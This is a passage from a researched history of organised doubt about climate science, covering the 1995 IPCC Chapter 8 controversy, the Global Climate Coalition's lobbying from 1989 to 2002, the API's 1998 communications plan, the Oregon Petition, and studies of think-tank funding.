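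The mismatch in timing was real, and climate modellers had not fully explained it. The institute's solar explanation was much weaker. Satellites had found that the sun's output varies by about 0.1 percent over the sunspot cycle, which is about 0.24 watts per square metre when averaged over the globe, after subtracting reflected light. By the standard formula, the rise in carbon dioxide from 280 to about 353 parts per million had added 1.2 watts, five times as much. If 0.24 watts had caused half a degree of warming, doubling carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts, would cause 7.7 °C. The institute's explanation therefore required a climate so sensitive that carbon dioxide would be more dangerous.

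The satellite record was only about ten years old, so the sun might have changed more over the century than it did within one cycle. Even a change four times as large would imply 1.9 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the 1.2 watts from carbon dioxide should have warmed the planet too. Fernau, a scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, answered the institute with a chart that averaged sunspot counts over the preceding 33 years. Such an average is centred 16 years earlier, so the choice of averaging method can shift the apparent match with temperature.

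The report's authors briefed White House staff. John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff and an engineer who distrusted climate models, took the report seriously. But the administration was already cautious about acting on global warming before it had the report. In May 1989 its budget office had asked Hansen to change his testimony to Congress. That month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend*, the president's spokesman warned that decisions made without sound data might force cuts that were "neither realistic nor economically sound".

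Other scientists were writing to Bush's staff. Richard Lindzen of MIT and Jerome Namias of Scripps told the president in September that warming forecasts were too inaccurate to be useful, according to a press report reprinted by MasterResource, a free-market blog. The climate modeller Warren Washington wrote to Bush's science adviser, with a copy to Sununu. In *Correspondence Warren Washington to D Allan Bromley*, he acknowledged that modellers still had to refine how they modelled uncertain processes such as clouds, and urged continued support for research.

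The IPCC's first science report followed in 1990. Its workshops involved 170 scientists from 25 countries, and another 200 reviewed the result. Meadows, an environmental scientist and columnist, quoted *Science* magazine's finding of "virtual unanimity" among greenhouse experts that serious warming was coming. The National Academies nonetheless cited the Marshall Institute's report, alongside work by Lindzen, as a challenge to conventional wisdom. Officials who already preferred to wait could cite three distinguished physicists, though most specialists rejected their argument. The United States continued to oppose binding limits until 1996.

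### Chapter 8 and the meeting in Madrid

In 1995 the IPCC was finishing its second assessment. Chapter 8 of the volume on climate science covered whether the climate had changed more than natural variation could explain (detection) and whether people had caused the change (attribution). Its lead author was Benjamin Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who was known among scientists for rigorous statistics.

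Critics once had a good argument on attribution. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, credit the climatologist Patrick Michaels with correctly noting that models of carbon dioxide alone did not fit the observations. These models implied about 1 °C of warming, twice the observed amount, with more in the north than in the south. Modellers then added sulphate particles from burning coal and oil, which reflect sunlight and cool mainly the Northern Hemisphere. With these included, the modelled pattern of warming matched the observed one, and the match improved over time, as expected if human influence was growing.

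The pattern alone still had about a 10 percent chance of being random. Scientists therefore also relied on basic physics and on tree rings, glaciers and ice cores, which suggest that a natural rise of half a degree in a century happens perhaps once in a thousand years. The sun was an unlikely cause because a brighter sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere was cooling. Greenhouse gases would cool it, although ozone loss explained part of the cooling.

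Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve a summary for policymakers line by line and accept the chapters as a whole. Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, took part and later signed Santer's defence, so he is a party to the dispute as well as a witness. He and the historian Paul Edwards report that Saudi Arabia led the opposition to Chapter 8, and that its delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the Global Climate Coalition's representative. Kenya's delegate wanted to drop the chapter. The chair asked the objectors to work out new wording with the authors. No Saudi delegate came to those talks, but the Kenyan delegate listened to the scientists for hours and then told the full meeting that the chapter was now well written.

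The key paragraph of the approved summary is three-quarters caveats. It ends with the judgment that the evidence, on balance, points to "a discernible human influence on global climate".

In early December Santer revised the chapter to reflect the comments. He removed its concluding summary, partly because no other chapter had one and this one already opened with an executive summary. Nobody reviewed the revised text before the full IPCC accepted the report in Rome that month.

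### The accusation and the answer

The following May the Global Climate Coalition (1996) circulated a nine-page comparison of the October draft with the published chapter, titled "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". Santer (1996) told colleagues that it was the basis for an article in the trade paper Energy Daily and an editorial in the Washington Times. In a later email he objected to the phrase "scientific cleansing", which echoed ethnic cleansing in Bosnia and Rwanda.

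Seitz took the charge to a national audience on 12 June in the Wall Street Journal. In *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that more than 15 sections of Chapter 8 had been changed or deleted after scientists accepted it, and that nearly all the changes removed hints of scepticism. He quoted three deleted passages, including the statement that "no study to date has positively attributed all or part" of the observed change to human causes. He did not know who had made the main changes, but said that Santer must presumably take the major responsibility. He had not attended the Madrid meeting, and he did not contact Santer or the IPCC before publishing.

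Seitz had left open the question of intent, but others made the accusation stronger as they repeated it. The next day the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *IPCC* (1996), an online post by a free-market think tank, called the IPCC a "scam" and its consensus of 2,500 experts "a consensus of two". On 11 July the Journal printed a letter in which Singer said that somebody had tampered with the report "for political purposes".

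Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the Journal on 25 June. They wrote that IPCC procedures had required the changes in response to reviewers' comments. They also said that the October draft had already concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", and that about a fifth of the published chapter still dealt with uncertainties. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, and two colleagues added that Seitz had mistaken the October draft for the accepted text. The delegates in Madrid had accepted the chapter only on condition that the authors revise it.

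Both sides overstated the rules. Seitz claimed that nothing permitted changes after acceptance, while Santer claimed that the rules required them. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited such changes. Authors had to respond to comments, but no rule set when a chapter became final. Seitz had found a real gap, although none of the 96 governments at Madrid challenged the changes. The IPCC closed the gap in 1999. Apart from minor edits, authors may now change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, and must list the changes.

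*Nature* had called the coalition's charges politically motivated and largely false, but conceded that the revision might have produced "a subtle shift" in favour of the report's conclusions. Singer's best question was why a chapter should conform to its summary instead of the reverse. Critics also noticed that in November 1995 the US State Department had asked the IPCC's leaders to see that authors modified their chapters after Madrid, according to an open letter reprinted in Noecotown's *What Consensus Part5 to IPCC past Chairman* (2010). Bolin cited the same request as evidence that the revision was proper.

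The deleted sentence was consistent with the summary, since several studies together can make a human cause likely even if none proves it alone. But a hurried reader could easily have seen a contradiction, and Santer's opponents had a strong incentive to encourage that reading. Santer had good reason to clarify the passage, though keeping the sentence and adding an explanation would have been safer.

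Accounts differ on how the Journal handled the replies. All Our Yesterdays' *June 25, 1996* (2025) quotes the claim in *Merchants of Doubt* that the editors published Santer's letter only after three tries, "heavily edited" and without the names of his co-signers. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological Society and UCAR, two bodies representing atmospheric scientists, confirms that the Journal dropped the names but calls the other changes minor. The editors cut the letter from Bolin and his colleagues by more than half and removed its account of the review process that Seitz had attacked.

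The exchange of letters continued into September, and Santer spent most of his summer on it. RealClimate's *Reply to the Seitz, Singer, and Elsaesser letters* reproduces his complaints that the attacks had harmed his family's well-being and that his critics avoided the peer review they claimed to defend. Seitz gave some support to the second complaint that summer, when he told a reporter that the Marshall Institute's pamphlets were not peer reviewed and represented opinion.

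### Geneva, July 1996

Governments met in Geneva from 8 to 19 July to discuss limits on greenhouse gases. On the 17th Timothy Wirth, an American under-secretary of state, quoted the IPCC report at length, called the science "convincing" and announced that the United States would, for the first time, support a binding target. The next day the conference received the UNFCCC's *Ministerial Declaration* (1996), in which ministers endorsed the report, repeated the "discernible human influence" finding and called for legally binding limits on developed countries' emissions.

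The conference took note of the declaration but did not adopt it. Russia and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, objected to it outright, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*. In the working sessions, the European Union, the United States, Japan and many small island states endorsed the IPCC report as a basis for urgent action. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Nigeria and Australia, among others, thought it was too early for recommendations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996). OPEC's representative said that the IPCC "broke the rules" by implying that scientists agreed. The accusation resembled Seitz's, but oil producers and other developing countries had already blocked agreement on the report in March, three months before his article.

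The attack on Santer did not stop the United States from changing its policy, and may have come too late to do so. It was more useful later, to people who needed a reason to reject the report. On 29 July the Oil & Gas Journal's *New climate change offensive* (1996) urged the oil industry to respond to Geneva by pointing out the report's "many weaknesses".

### Money or conviction

The article that Global Policy Forum republished called scientists of this kind "talent for hire". Oreskes and Conway argue instead that the physicists had spent the Cold War defending American capitalism and came to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Critics who read their book as an accusation of bribery overlook this argument.

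Conviction fits the order of events better than oil money does. Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg founded their institute to defend missile defence, in which oil companies had no particular stake, and by most accounts conservative foundations paid for its early work. All three had secure reputations. The contrarians' published arguments also show what worried them. Seitz warned in his article that carbon taxes would have an "almost certainly destructive impact" on the world's economies, though he demanded more certainty about human influence on the climate than he needed for this forecast. Singer, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, called the Kyoto Protocol a threat to "personal freedom, economic growth, and national sovereignty".

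Money is harder to dismiss as a motive in Singer's case, because he had consulted for oil companies and the secondhand smoke report was backed by tobacco money. But people usually pay consultants who already agree with them, so the payments don't establish whether his views or the money came first. No private document comparable to the tobacco or Exxon memos has shown that any of the four disbelieved what he said in public.

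The book's defenders and critics both tend to judge the four men's record as a whole. The American Mind's *Manufacturing Consensus on Climate Change* (2024) lists Nierenberg and Seitz among "very prominent scientists" who doubted the danger, which is true but little help in judging whether their arguments were sound. The book is most convincing on the 1990s, when Singer kept blaming volcanoes for ozone loss after researchers had ruled them out, and Seitz accused Santer without speaking to him. It is least convincing on 1983, when Nierenberg's caution was common among scientists.

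The physicists and the industry helped each other, whether or not they were sincere. Seitz did not say where he had got his material, but the coalition had been circulating its comparison of the two texts for about three weeks. In his letter of 11 July, Singer credited an "industry group" with having "first uncovered the alterations".

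## The Global Climate Coalition, 1989 to 2002

The "industry group" in Singer's letter was almost certainly the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), which had been fighting mandatory limits on greenhouse gases for seven years. Reporters already had the GCC's comparison of the two drafts.

The GCC began in June 1989 as a project of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), when sixteen organizations started meeting monthly. Brulle, whose study is the fullest history of the coalition, gives two reasons for the timing. In the summer of 1988, James Hansen had told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun, which companies considered a "very alarmist presentation". The Montreal Protocol had also just shown that governments could agree on mandatory limits for an industrial gas.

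DuPont supplied the coalition's first witness before Congress, its employee W. Ross Stevens III. On 27 July 1989, sixteen months after the company announced it would end its CFC business, Stevens testified that evidence of harm from climate change was inconclusive and possibly exaggerated, and did not yet justify action. He also said the United States should not act alone, the lesson DuPont had drawn from the American aerosol ban.

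### Members, money and control

The coalition had 43 members within weeks and 79 at its peak in June 1991. After that the number varied between 45 and 70 until 2000. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of the membership, and coal companies, steel companies and the railroads that hauled coal made up another 22 percent. Oil and gas companies made up 15 percent, and chemical and transport companies 12 percent each. The API, the oil industry's trade association, also represented all the big oil companies in the coalition.

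Brulle stresses that oil and gas companies never made up most of the membership. *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report by the Climate Investigations Center, the campaigning group that collected most of the coalition's surviving papers, puts oil, coal and utilities together "at helm". Their membership counts are close, with these industries at 57 percent in the Center's count and about 59 percent in Brulle's. The Center has a point about the senior posts, though. The first chairman, Tom Lambrix, came from Phillips Petroleum, and William O'Keefe of the API chaired the operating committee from 1994 and later ran the whole organization.

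John Shlaes, who became the coalition's executive director in the early 1990s, came from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association. The institute had helped run a 1991 campaign whose stated aim, according to Supran's testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". But job titles don't show who won the arguments inside the coalition, and Brulle concludes that the actual distribution of power remains unknown.

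Members' dues, which ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 per company in 1994, paid for the work. Tax filings for 1994 to 2001 record spending of $8.3 million, with a peak of just over $2 million in 1997. That total excludes members' own lobbying. It also excludes the first five years, when NAM supported the coalition, and no accounts are available for that period. The Center counts $63 million in political contributions from coalition members to members of Congress between 1989 and 1999, but companies like these had many reasons to donate, and nobody knows how much of the money was related to climate.

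The Center also reports that the coalition's budget went from $1 million in dues over eighteen months to $3 million over two years after 1995. It calls this a tripling, but the yearly rate a little more than doubled. Little is known about how the coalition divided the money, except for its "IPCC Tracker", a budget for following the IPCC's work. The Tracker took about 30 percent of committee spending from 1994 to 1996, and the Center treats it as evidence of the coalition's main goal. But it came to some $78,000 in 1996, roughly 6 percent of that year's dues.

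The GCC only partly fits the label "front group," which Bergquist and David (2024) give it in *Business (In-)Action*, a working paper on the International Chamber of Commerce. A front group presents itself as independent of its funders, but the GCC gave Congress lists of its members. It was less open abroad. At the Geneva conference of July 1996, 28 people registered as its delegates, and another 17 from member companies, including all three members of its science committee who attended, wore the badges of eight other organizations. Bergquist and David also found that the chamber's energy committee, led by oil companies, had built close ties with the GCC before 1992. The chamber had worked with the United Nations for decades and could offer access that an American lobby lacked.

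### What the coalition did

Brulle sorts the coalition's work into contesting climate science, commissioning economic studies, public relations and lobbying.

The coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee, staffed mostly by utility, coal and oil employees, handled its scientific work. Porter Womeldorff of Illinois Power, a coal-burning utility, listed topics on which climate science was uncertain and organized papers about them. The topics included climate models, sea level, the temperature record and changes in the sun. All were open to fair questions in the early 1990s, but the coalition, like DuPont with ozone, used uncertainty only as a reason to expect less harm.

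In 1995, shortly before governments met in Berlin, the coalition sponsored *Changing Weather*, a study by the commercial weather forecaster AccuWeather. The study concluded that the past century's slight warming fell within the limits of natural variability and that severe weather had not increased. Climate scientists dismissed the study as inaccurate and pointed to a report from the U.S. government's National Climatic Data Center that contradicted it.

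The coalition was less open about a study of the health effects of warming. In 1996 the Exxon scientist Dennis Devlin advised the science committee to find "scientific leaders with 'diverse' views" and to criticize the models that linked warming to disease. The committee looked for a spokesman with "a medical degree and some reputation" and apparently found none. It then hired the American Council on Science and Health, a think tank that already received money from Mobil's foundation, and obtained editorial discretion over the final text. In 1997 the council published a report on the same subject that called the health effects of warming hypothetical and disclosed no funding from the coalition. The Center found no copy of the commissioned paper in the coalition's files, so the conclusion that this report was the commissioned paper is an inference, though a strong one.

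In July 1989, weeks after the coalition began, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the first economic study. It estimated that cutting carbon emissions 20 percent by 2000 would raise electricity costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. Grist points out that this kind of calculation ignores the health benefits of cutting emissions and the savings from avoiding climate damage. In the two-country example, a cut costs 10 and, at p = 0.5, is worth 20 to each country. A reader who sees only the cost will think that cutting is a loss, however likely the harm is.

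During the negotiations of the early 1990s, the coalition claimed that emission limits could cost up to 2.4 percent of national output and bring no net economic benefit. An economist may reasonably study only the costs, especially in 1989, when hardly anyone could put a price on climate damage, but the coalition's claim also covered the benefits. Paul Bernstein, a major author of its studies, later told the researcher Benjamin Franta that they had intentionally not fully examined the cost of failing to act.

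The coalition hired E. Bruce Harrison for public relations. He had developed the chemical industry's attack on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. His job was to keep the science looking uncertain, win support for the coalition's position and find outside experts to endorse it. Some of his talking points were defensible when he wrote them. For example, a 1994 claim that the IPCC had reported no evidence directly linking emissions to global temperatures was close to the truth until the IPCC's second assessment a year later. The coalition also paid people to argue its case in editorials as credible third parties. This is harder to defend because it depends on readers not knowing about the payment.

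In his plan for 1994 and 1995, Harrison predicted that economic consequences would "attract more attention than statements about scientific uncertainties", especially if "people on Main Street" could see what was at stake for them. The Intercept quotes the plan in *Documents Show How Polluting Industries Mobilized to Block Climate Action*.

The coalition lobbied in Congress, in the executive branch and at the international talks. Brulle found that it testified to Congress eighteen times. In 1996 and 1997 it met senior officials at least ten times. Officials routinely consult industry, so these meetings were not improper in themselves. The State Department also asked for the coalition's views before the Geneva conference. The coalition's science committee replied with a paper that repeated the coalition's complaints about Santer and objected to the phrase "discernible human influence".

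### Voluntary measures, 1992 to 1995

In 1992 governments agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and opened it for signature in Rio de Janeiro. The GCC wanted a voluntary approach based on new technology. It held a press conference on the eve of the IPCC's 1992 report, at which Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer said there was "essentially no scientific evidence for global warming". In Rio it handed out a video, *The Greening of Planet Earth*, to promote the claim that more carbon dioxide would increase harvests.

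The coalition also demanded that developing countries cut their emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle, drawing on a book by the Greenpeace campaigner Jeremy Leggett, argues that it did this because it knew developing countries would refuse, which would rule out binding cuts for everyone. The demand had some basis, since a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted.

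The American government already opposed binding limits on emissions, and it got a treaty without them. The GCC was willing to accept a climate treaty as long as it required no one to cut emissions, so it urged the Senate to approve this one. The Senate did so by voice vote that October.

Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 put that at risk. The convention required each country to publish a plan, and during 1993 the administration had to choose between mandatory limits and voluntary programmes. The GCC testified four times that year and hired Harrison. The plan Clinton released in October relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition told NAM that it had "played a pivotal role", and Harrison claimed much the same in his promotional material, adding that the campaign had helped to avoid strict energy taxes. Both had reason to exaggerate, because the coalition was reporting to the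 association that had created it and Harrison was trying to attract clients.

During 1994 the administration came to think that voluntary measures would not be enough. The GCC warned in its communications plan that UN agencies and other groups were driving events towards an outcome "inimical to the interests of the GCC and the U.S. economy", and that it had 18 to 24 months to influence American decisions. In April 1995 it sent 25 delegates to Berlin for the first conference of the countries that had joined the convention. They failed to prevent the Berlin Mandate, in which governments agreed to negotiate "quantified limitations and reduction objectives" with deadlines. The talks were to finish in 1997.

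Harrison reported to the coalition again that July. He proposed to concentrate on the districts of key members of Congress, recruit local business leaders there and find an independent economist to speak for the coalition's position. The campaign would argue that the science was uncertain, that limits would be costly and that a treaty would weaken American sovereignty.

### The primer of December 1995

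Five months later the coalition received a draft paper, "Predicting Future Climate Change: A Primer," from Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist who co-chaired its science committee with Womeldorff. Bernstein wrote it in response to the IPCC's second assessment, with help from John Kinsman of the Edison Electric Institute. The draft became public only because lawyers obtained it in two lawsuits that car dealers brought against state officials.

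Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* quotes Bernstein's conclusion that the basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential impact of human emissions, "is well established and cannot be denied". He still listed the remaining uncertainties and devoted the draft's last five pages to what he called contrarian theories, such as those of Michaels and Richard Lindzen. He thought they raised "interesting questions" but did not offer "convincing arguments against the conventional model of greenhouse gas emission-induced climate change".

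The committee removed those five pages. Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* compares Bernstein's draft with the text the committee approved, which called claims of a significant human impact so far "unsubstantiated given the many limitations and uncertainties" in the studies. According to DeSmog's *The ‘Historical Jigsaw of Climate Deception’* (2019), the 1996 minutes included a suggestion that the contrarian research "may be dealt with in a future paper". In the same month as the draft, the coalition's bulletin had cited Lindzen and Michaels and stated that "no credible scientific evidence exists" that people had caused climate change.

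Brulle goes too far when he describes the draft as showing that human-driven climate change was "an established fact". In the quoted passages, Bernstein called the *potential* impact of emissions well established, and someone could accept that and still doubt that the warming so far was man-made. The committee's approved text is therefore compatible with Bernstein's best-known sentence. Bernstein's verdict on the contrarians is much more awkward for the coalition, which publicly recommended their work while its own expert found it unconvincing. Two committee members drafted the criticism of the contrarian theories and the committee deleted it, so it is too simple to say that the GCC's scientists rejected those theories.

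In April 2009 the New York Times reported on its front page that the coalition had ignored its scientists, and contrasted the primer with a public "backgrounder" that disputed the science. A reader then pointed out another version of the backgrounder, which led to an editors' note described in SEJournal, the magazine of the Society of Environmental Journalists. The coalition had distributed this version in 1998, and some form of it had existed as early as 1995. It acknowledged that greenhouse gases could contribute to warming and said that scientists disagreed about "the rate and magnitude". The reporter, Andrew Revkin, called the error his worst misstep in 26 years, but maintained that the deletion of Bernstein's criticism was still news. The correction did not affect that point, because the newer backgrounder also omitted the criticism.

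### From science to cost

Doubt about the science had been useful to the coalition partly because American policy depended on it. Edwards and Schneider note that the government officially justified its preference for more research and no binding targets by claiming that the science was highly uncertain. In July 1996, after the attack on Santer had failed to discredit the IPCC report, the Clinton administration accepted the science and endorsed a binding target. More doubt was unlikely to reverse that decision. But the Senate could still refuse to approve a treaty, and senators who accepted the science could oppose one on other grounds.

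BP left the coalition in October. In a statement quoted by the Climate Investigations Center, it said that people should consider climate policy without waiting for conclusive proof, once society took the possibility of climate change seriously and nobody could rule it out. DuPont had reasoned similarly about CFCs in 1986. Eight more companies had left by 2000, including four other oil companies and two carmakers. An association of foreign carmakers considered switching to a more moderate group because, according to its staff, the coalition's message was that there was "no scientific basis for global warming". Ford, which left in 1999, later said that it had questioned the science in the early 1990s and then "started listening". The coalition blamed Ford's departure on "misinformation by fringe environmental groups".

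Environmental campaigners and shareholder resolutions had put pressure on members, so conviction was not the only reason to leave. Members who left later also gave up little. A GCC official told Brulle that after Kyoto many American companies expected the treaty would never be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere".

The coalition's greatest success came in the Senate. O'Keefe, by then its chief executive, later said it met weekly with members of Congress in 1997. It worked with Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, to gather support for a resolution on the coming treaty. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed any agreement that did not require cuts from developing countries too or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed it by 95 votes to 0 in July 1997. The resolution was not a law, but a treaty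 needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 opponents can block one.

The unanimous vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of the science, because they could support both conditions without taking a position on it. A senator who feared warming could vote for the resolution in the hope of a treaty that included China, while one who thought warming a hoax could vote for it to prevent any treaty. Developing countries had already refused emissions commitments in the Berlin negotiations, so a vote cast for either reason had the same practical effect.

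That September the coalition and several trade associations formed the Global Climate Information Project, which launched a $13 million advertising campaign before the Kyoto conference in December, more than the GCC recorded spending on everything else in eight years. Its slogan was "It's not global and it won't work". In a commercial that Brulle described to The Intercept, someone cut the exempt countries out of a world map and held up what was left. Another advertisement showed smiling children above the words "Don't risk our economic future" and warned that the treaty would force families to restrict their use of oil, gasoline and electricity.

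The slogan had some merit, because a treaty that leaves out countries with fast-growing emissions will achieve less, and companies may move production to them. The advertisements portrayed the United States as about to cut emissions alone, which in the two-country example leaves a country worse off than doing nothing if p is below 0.25. But the protocol also bound Europe and Japan, and there was an argument for rich countries going first because they had emitted most of the carbon dioxide already in the air. DuPont had also insisted in the 1980s that controls be international, but it then supported the treaty that imposed them, whereas the GCC never backed binding limits of any kind.

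None of these arguments was new in 1997. The coalition had used all three of its main themes (uncertain science, high cost and the need for developing countries to take part) in testimony to Congress in September 1990, and Exxon's strategists had recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities" in 1989. Brulle told The Intercept that the idea of an industry moving from denial to delay is "historically inaccurate" because delay was always the aim. The coalition's bulletins were still attributing climate change to natural causes in 1999. But its biggest public efforts changed, from the AccuWeather study and the attack on Chapter 8 in 1995 and 1996 to messages about gasoline prices, family budgets and the exemption of developing countries in 1997 and 1998.

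### The American withdrawal and the end of the coalition

Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. Developed countries were to cut emissions to about 5 percent below their 1990 level by 2012, and developing countries had no targets. O'Keefe called the protocol "a terrible deal" and promised to defeat it. The coalition and the Information Project planned another publicity campaign, but a former GCC official recalled that "the appetite just wasn't there for it." Most members thought the Senate vote had already settled the matter and did not want to pay.

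The coalition commissioned studies of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost. In June 1998 it circulated an estimate by Wharton Economic Forecasting Associates that the protocol would cost a family of four $2,700. Two months later a trade newspaper, citing another study the coalition had sponsored, reported possible costs of up to $120 billion, compared with a White House estimate of $7 billion to $12 billion. The White House had reason to prefer a low figure. Neither estimate was tested, because Clinton did not submit the protocol to the Senate.

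President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote as proof of "a clear consensus" that the protocol was "an unfair and ineffective means" of dealing with climate change (White House, 2001). The wording closely resembles the 1997 slogan, though the argument was common among Republicans by then and need not have come from the advertisements. Bush also gave as a reason "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and the solutions to it, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Administration Speaks with Forked Tongue on Global Warming* (2002). Doubt about the science was still useful to a president who had decided against the treaty, five years after the previous administration had called that science convincing.

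On 21 June 2001 Paula Dobriansky, the under-secretary of state who led American climate diplomacy, was due to meet the GCC. Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* summarizes the talking points that her colleague Ken Brill had prepared. One reads, "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Another is a question about what international alternatives to Kyoto the coalition would support.

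The first line is the best-known evidence of the GCC's influence, but it is weaker than it looks. Brill was writing compliments for a friendly audience three months after the decision, and the briefing does not show that Dobriansky delivered them. "In part" could describe anything from a decisive argument to one letter among hundreds. The second line may be more informative, because Brill did not need to flatter anyone by asking what the coalition would accept, and the government was about to return to negotiations.

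The GCC was one of several industry visitors to the State Department that summer. For a meeting on 9 July, Brill briefed Dobriansky on the Climate Council, a separate lobby for coal and other companies whose director, Don Pearlman, also advised Saudi negotiators. Climate Files' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting* quotes Brill describing the council as "one of the most ardent opponents" of the protocol, which "prefers to keep a low profile". Two weeks later, at the reconvened talks in Bonn, Dobriansky publicly justified staying out of the protocol by citing the lack of a scientific basis for its emission targets and the exclusion of developing countries from them (State Department, 2001).

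The coalition she had met in June was much smaller than the one that had fought the protocol. After members left in the late 1990s, it reorganized in March 2000 as an association of trade associations, so companies no longer had to join under their own names. In July 2001 it sent the Senate a written statement opposing a bill on power plant pollution, and on 29 January 2002 it announced that it had disbanded.

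## Climate doubt after the Kyoto Protocol, 1998 to 2026

### A plan that measured success by opinion polls

The Global Climate Coalition could not interest its members in another advertising campaign after Kyoto, but in early 1998 the American Petroleum Institute (API) brought together a team to plan a new one. SourceWatch's *Global Climate Science Communications Plan (1998)* lists the team's members, who included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility, along with staff from the Marshall Institute and other free-market groups. It also names Candace Crandall of Fred Singer's Science and Environmental Policy Project, but notes that her involvement was later disputed.

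The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* set the goal that a majority of Americans, "including industry leadership", would recognize significant uncertainties in climate science, and that this would raise questions in Congress. The team planned to survey public opinion before the campaign and again at intervals. It would achieve victory when ordinary citizens recognized the uncertainties as part of the "conventional wisdom" and supporters of the Kyoto Protocol seemed "out of touch with reality", a phrase quoted in CIEL's *Smoke and Fumes* (2017). The team warned that it might never be able to declare victory unless climate change became a "non-issue", according to AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*.

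Most climate scientists in 1998 would have agreed that significant uncertainties existed. But the team measured success by what the public believed, so stronger evidence of warming would not have given it a reason to stop. In the two-country example, it wanted voters to hold a low p whatever researchers found. The mention of industry leadership suggests that some executives already accepted more of the science than the team liked. BP had left the coalition eighteen months earlier.

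The American Petroleum Institute team also proposed a Global Climate Science Data Center, a non-profit educational foundation in Washington with respected climate scientists on its advisory board. Companies and associations with "a major interest in the climate issue" would lend the center its first staff. The center would have been a front group unless it told the public where its staff came from.

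The New York Times reported on the leaked draft in April 1998. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1998), a member of the House said that oil companies had "decided" to spend millions of dollars on persuading the average citizen. That went further than the evidence, because the draft shows what its writers proposed, not whether anybody approved the budget.

### The Oregon Petition

In the spring of 1998, thousands of American scientists received a petition in the mail urging the government to reject the Kyoto Protocol. It said there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases were causing, or would in the foreseeable future cause, catastrophic heating. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who ran the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, organized the petition. Frederick Seitz wrote the cover letter, which mentioned that he was a past president of the National Academy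 of Sciences. The envelope also contained an article, co-written by Robinson, in the layout and typeface of the Academy's journal. The journal had not published it, and in April the Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

Robinson eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures. Anyone with a science degree could sign, including doctors and engineers, and millions of Americans have such degrees. In 2001 Scientific American sampled 30 of the 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and was able to identify 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three did not remember it, one had died and five did not reply. From this sample, the magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition.

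Two hundred is still a respectable number of dissenters, and there is no reason to think they were insincere. The wording also made signing easy, since someone who expected 2 °C of warming could still doubt that it would be catastrophic. Imitating the Academy's journal is harder to defend, because it misled readers about who had checked the article.

### Following the money through foundations

By the time the coalition disbanded in 2002, think tanks were doing much of the public arguing about climate science. They offered companies several advantages over a trade coalition. Donors could deduct their gifts from tax, and think tank staff could speak as policy experts. Think tanks also did not have to publish donors' names, so a company such as Ford could avoid the embarrassment of appearing on a membership list.

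The best-known attempt to measure this funding is Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* (2014). According to Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, Brulle listed 118 American organizations that he regarded as important to the movement against climate action. Using tax filings and a database of foundation grants from 2003 to 2010, he was able to compile the income of 91 of them, which 140 foundations had supported. These 91 organizations together took in just over $900 million a year, of which about $64 million, or 7 percent, was traceable foundation money, mostly from conservative foundations.

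Some newspapers reported the larger figure as a billion dollars a year spent on fighting climate action. Brulle had warned against that reading, because many of these organizations also work on taxes, schools or defence, and their filings don't separate climate spending from the rest. The $64 million has the same problem, since a foundation that supports a think tank may not care about its climate work. The database also omits gifts made directly by companies and individuals, so it undercounts donations. The study therefore measures the size of the organizations that took part, and they could have spent only a small fraction of that on climate.

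The study's other main finding is that the funding became harder to trace. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Dark Money Dominates in Climate Change Denial* reports that the ExxonMobil Foundation and foundations linked to the Koch family, owners of an oil and chemicals conglomerate, gave openly between 2003 and 2007. After that, their traceable grants to these organizations largely stopped, while more money arrived through Donors Trust, a fund that passes on gifts without naming the givers. By 2010 it supplied about a quarter of the traceable foundation money. The timing suggests that the earlier donors had switched to Donors Trust, but Brulle could not show this. At least some of the decline may be real, because ExxonMobil announced in 2008 that it would stop funding several groups whose climate views had become a distraction.

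In a 2016 article in Nature Climate Change, the Yale sociologist Justin Farrell mapped the network of 164 organizations and 4,556 people with ties to them, such as staff and board members. He also used software to compare what the organizations had written about climate from 1993 to 2013 with texts from three news outlets, American presidents and Congress. Organizations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch foundations were more central in the network, and their language more closely resembled the news and political texts.

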